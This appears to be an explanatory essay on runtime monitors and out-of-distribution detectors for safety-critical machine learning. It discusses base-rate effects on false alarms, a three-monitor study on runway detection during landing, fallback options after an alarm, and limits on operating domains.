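When unfamiliar inputs are rare, a detector's false alarms can far outnumber the unfamiliar inputs it catches, even if its error rates are low. For example, a detector might catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and raise a false alarm on 5% of familiar ones. If 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, then out of 1,000 inputs the detector catches 0.95 unfamiliar ones on average and raises 0.05 × 999 = 49.95 false alarms, or about 53 false alarms for each unfamiliar input it catches.

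*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives the general formula:

share of alarms that are correct = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. With D = 95% and F = 5%, the same detector gives very different results:

| Unfamiliar inputs | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
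| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |

If 1 in 1,000 inputs is outside the designed range, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. At a 5% false-alarm rate and EVA02-L's 35% detection rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k, there would be about 143 false alarms for each correct one.

Engineers can easily overlook this effect when they test a detector on a collection with many targets. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a detector that averaged 95.5% correct alarms across two collections where targets made up 100% and 82% of the items. In a third collection, where targets made up 10.5%, only 18.3% of its alarms were correct, compared with the 17.7% the formula predicts.

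The problem is worse for a camera that takes ten pictures a second, since a 5% false-alarm rate means 30 false alarms a minute. The software could wait for three alarms in a row. If errors on successive pictures were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01% and still catch 86% of unfamiliar scenes on the first three pictures. But successive pictures are nearly the same, so glare that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next two.

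### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing:

- An ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against fixed limits. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and within 4 degrees of the runway's direction, for example, and must not roll more than 10 degrees.
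- An unfamiliar-input monitor measures each picture's brightness, saturation, number of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are). It rejects a picture if any of these is extreme by the standards of the training data.
- A model-error monitor records the internal values behind the network's correct detections in training and draws boxes around them. It rejects a detection whose values fall outside the boxes.

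The researchers trained a small network on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 others. They counted an answer as wrong if the network missed the runway, marked it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the pictures. The first three columns of results are shares of all the test pictures:

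| Monitor | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers missed | Right answers rejected | Rejections that were wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But they also rejected 41% of all the pictures, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Among the pictures that all three accepted, the network was still wrong on 17.7%, not much less than the 20.2% without monitors. Only the model-error monitor was clearly better than chance at picking out wrong answers.

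The unfamiliar-input monitor proved more useful when the researchers damaged the pictures. The damage didn't change the recorded position and attitude, so the ODD monitor could not detect it. With medium out-of-focus blur, the network was wrong on 42% of pictures, and the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected all of them. With medium fog, it rejected 79%, although the network was right on 74%. With medium frosted blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, the network was wrong on 39% of pictures, but the monitor rejected only 19%, the same as without any blur.

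The model-error monitor did badly on damaged pictures. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82 of every 100 pictures, and the monitor caught only 5 of those 82 errors. The monitor depends on the network's internal values, which the noise also disturbs. Dario and colleagues therefore suggest filtering out unfamiliar pictures first.

The researchers deliberately used a simple monitor for unfamiliar pictures, and a larger network would probably make fewer errors. They still conclude that the monitors reject too many good answers to be used in safety-critical systems.

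### What follows an alarm

An alarm is useful only if there is something safer to do than accept the network's answer. Müller and Hein mention human intervention, switching to a safe state and declining to give a prediction. Declining is enough for the helicopter weight estimator, because the old pessimistic estimate is still available.

For a machine that moves, engineers can add a simpler controller that does less but is easier to verify. When the monitor raises an alarm, a warehouse robot might switch from a network that plans its route to a program that only brakes. The program must not rely on the camera that caused the alarm, and the robot needs enough room to stop. At 2 metres per second, a robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared takes 2 metres to stop. If the monitor needs half a second to raise the alarm, the robot travels another metre before it brakes. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026)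 found that detectors for learned controllers can separate normal from abnormal conditions well and still raise the alarm late, so a good AUC, which measures that separation, doesn't show that the robot will stop in time.

A person also needs time to take over. At 140 knots, a typical landing speed for an airliner, an alarm at 3 nautical miles leaves the pilot about 77 seconds, while one at 0.08 nautical miles leaves about two. Frequent false alarms can slow the response further, because a pilot who has dismissed 50 of them may be slow to believe the next.

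Sometimes the fallback is itself dangerous. If a car stops in a fast freeway lane, other cars may hit it. Suppose driving on through an unfamiliar scene leads to a crash 10% of the time, driving on through a familiar scene is safe, and a sudden stop leads to a crash 0.5% of the time. If only 1.9% of alarms are correct, driving on after an alarm leads to a crash about 0.19% of the time, so stopping at every alarm would cause more crashes than ignoring them all. A better detector, or a gentler response such as slowing down, could reverse this result.

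A last-moment alarm from a monitor cannot make a system safe if there is no safe fallback. Engineers then have to move the decision earlier, for example by having an aircraft abandon its approach while it still has height and time. If they can't, they should not give the network sole control.

### When nobody can specify the domain

Dario and colleagues acknowledge a basic objection to input limits, which is that engineers mostly use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain in which the system has to work. If they could describe every picture of a runway, they would hardly need a network to find a runway. The objection is even stronger for general-purpose language models, because people value being able to ask them about almost anything.

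The detector results partly support the objection. The model that matches pictures with words missed 6.0% of the foreign objects when it was given their names, and 51.3% when it was given a language model's guesses about what might appear. Engineers who add a detector therefore still need to anticipate unfamiliar inputs.

Engineers can limit where a system works without describing every input it may receive there. Dario and colleagues could easily specify the distance and angles from which the network should find a runway, even though nobody can specify which patterns of pixels make one. The ODD also required clear daylight and good weather, but the monitor could check only position and attitude because the dataset did not record the weather or lighting.

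Incomplete limits can still remove a known hazard. O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019), in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, trained a network to move a simulated robot to a goal up to 50 inches away without hitting a moving obstacle. In 100,000 simulations, it hit the obstacle only when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away. The researchers then replaced any goal beyond 37.97 inches with 37.97 before it reached the network, and ran 100,000 new simulations:

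| Outcome | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the original goal safely | 90.35% | 95.19% |
| Failed without a collision | 4.18% | 4.81% |
| Hit the obstacle | 5.47% | 0.007% |

With a nearer goal, the network made the robot wait for the obstacle to pass. The robot could still reach the original goal because it kept moving after reaching the nearer one. The researchers had found one dangerous region and blocked it, without specifying the domain any further. But the case was unusually favourable because three numbers described each simulation completely, all the collisions were in one region, and the new simulations came from the same distribution as the old. O'Brien and colleagues do not expect such limits to raise the success rate in general.

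The same approach can work for a general-purpose model that does one job. A company that uses a language model to read invoices can accept only the languages and document lengths it has tested, and send every invoice above a certain amount to a person. These limits barely restrict what an invoice may contain, but they reduce the damage from a misreading. This approach doesn't help with a chatbot that has to answer any question, because restricting the questions would remove much of what its users want.

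Limits also make the system give fewer answers, and how much that matters depends on what happens when it rejects an input. In the landing study, the position and attitude limits caught wrong answers on 4.6% of all the pictures but also rejected right answers on 15.9%. That is a poor result if the only aim is to catch errors, but the limits also keep the network in the conditions for which its engineers built and tested it. Losing those answers is mostly an inconvenience if a pilot can fly the approach as usual whenever the system gives no answer, but a pilotless aircraft could be left with no way to find the runway.
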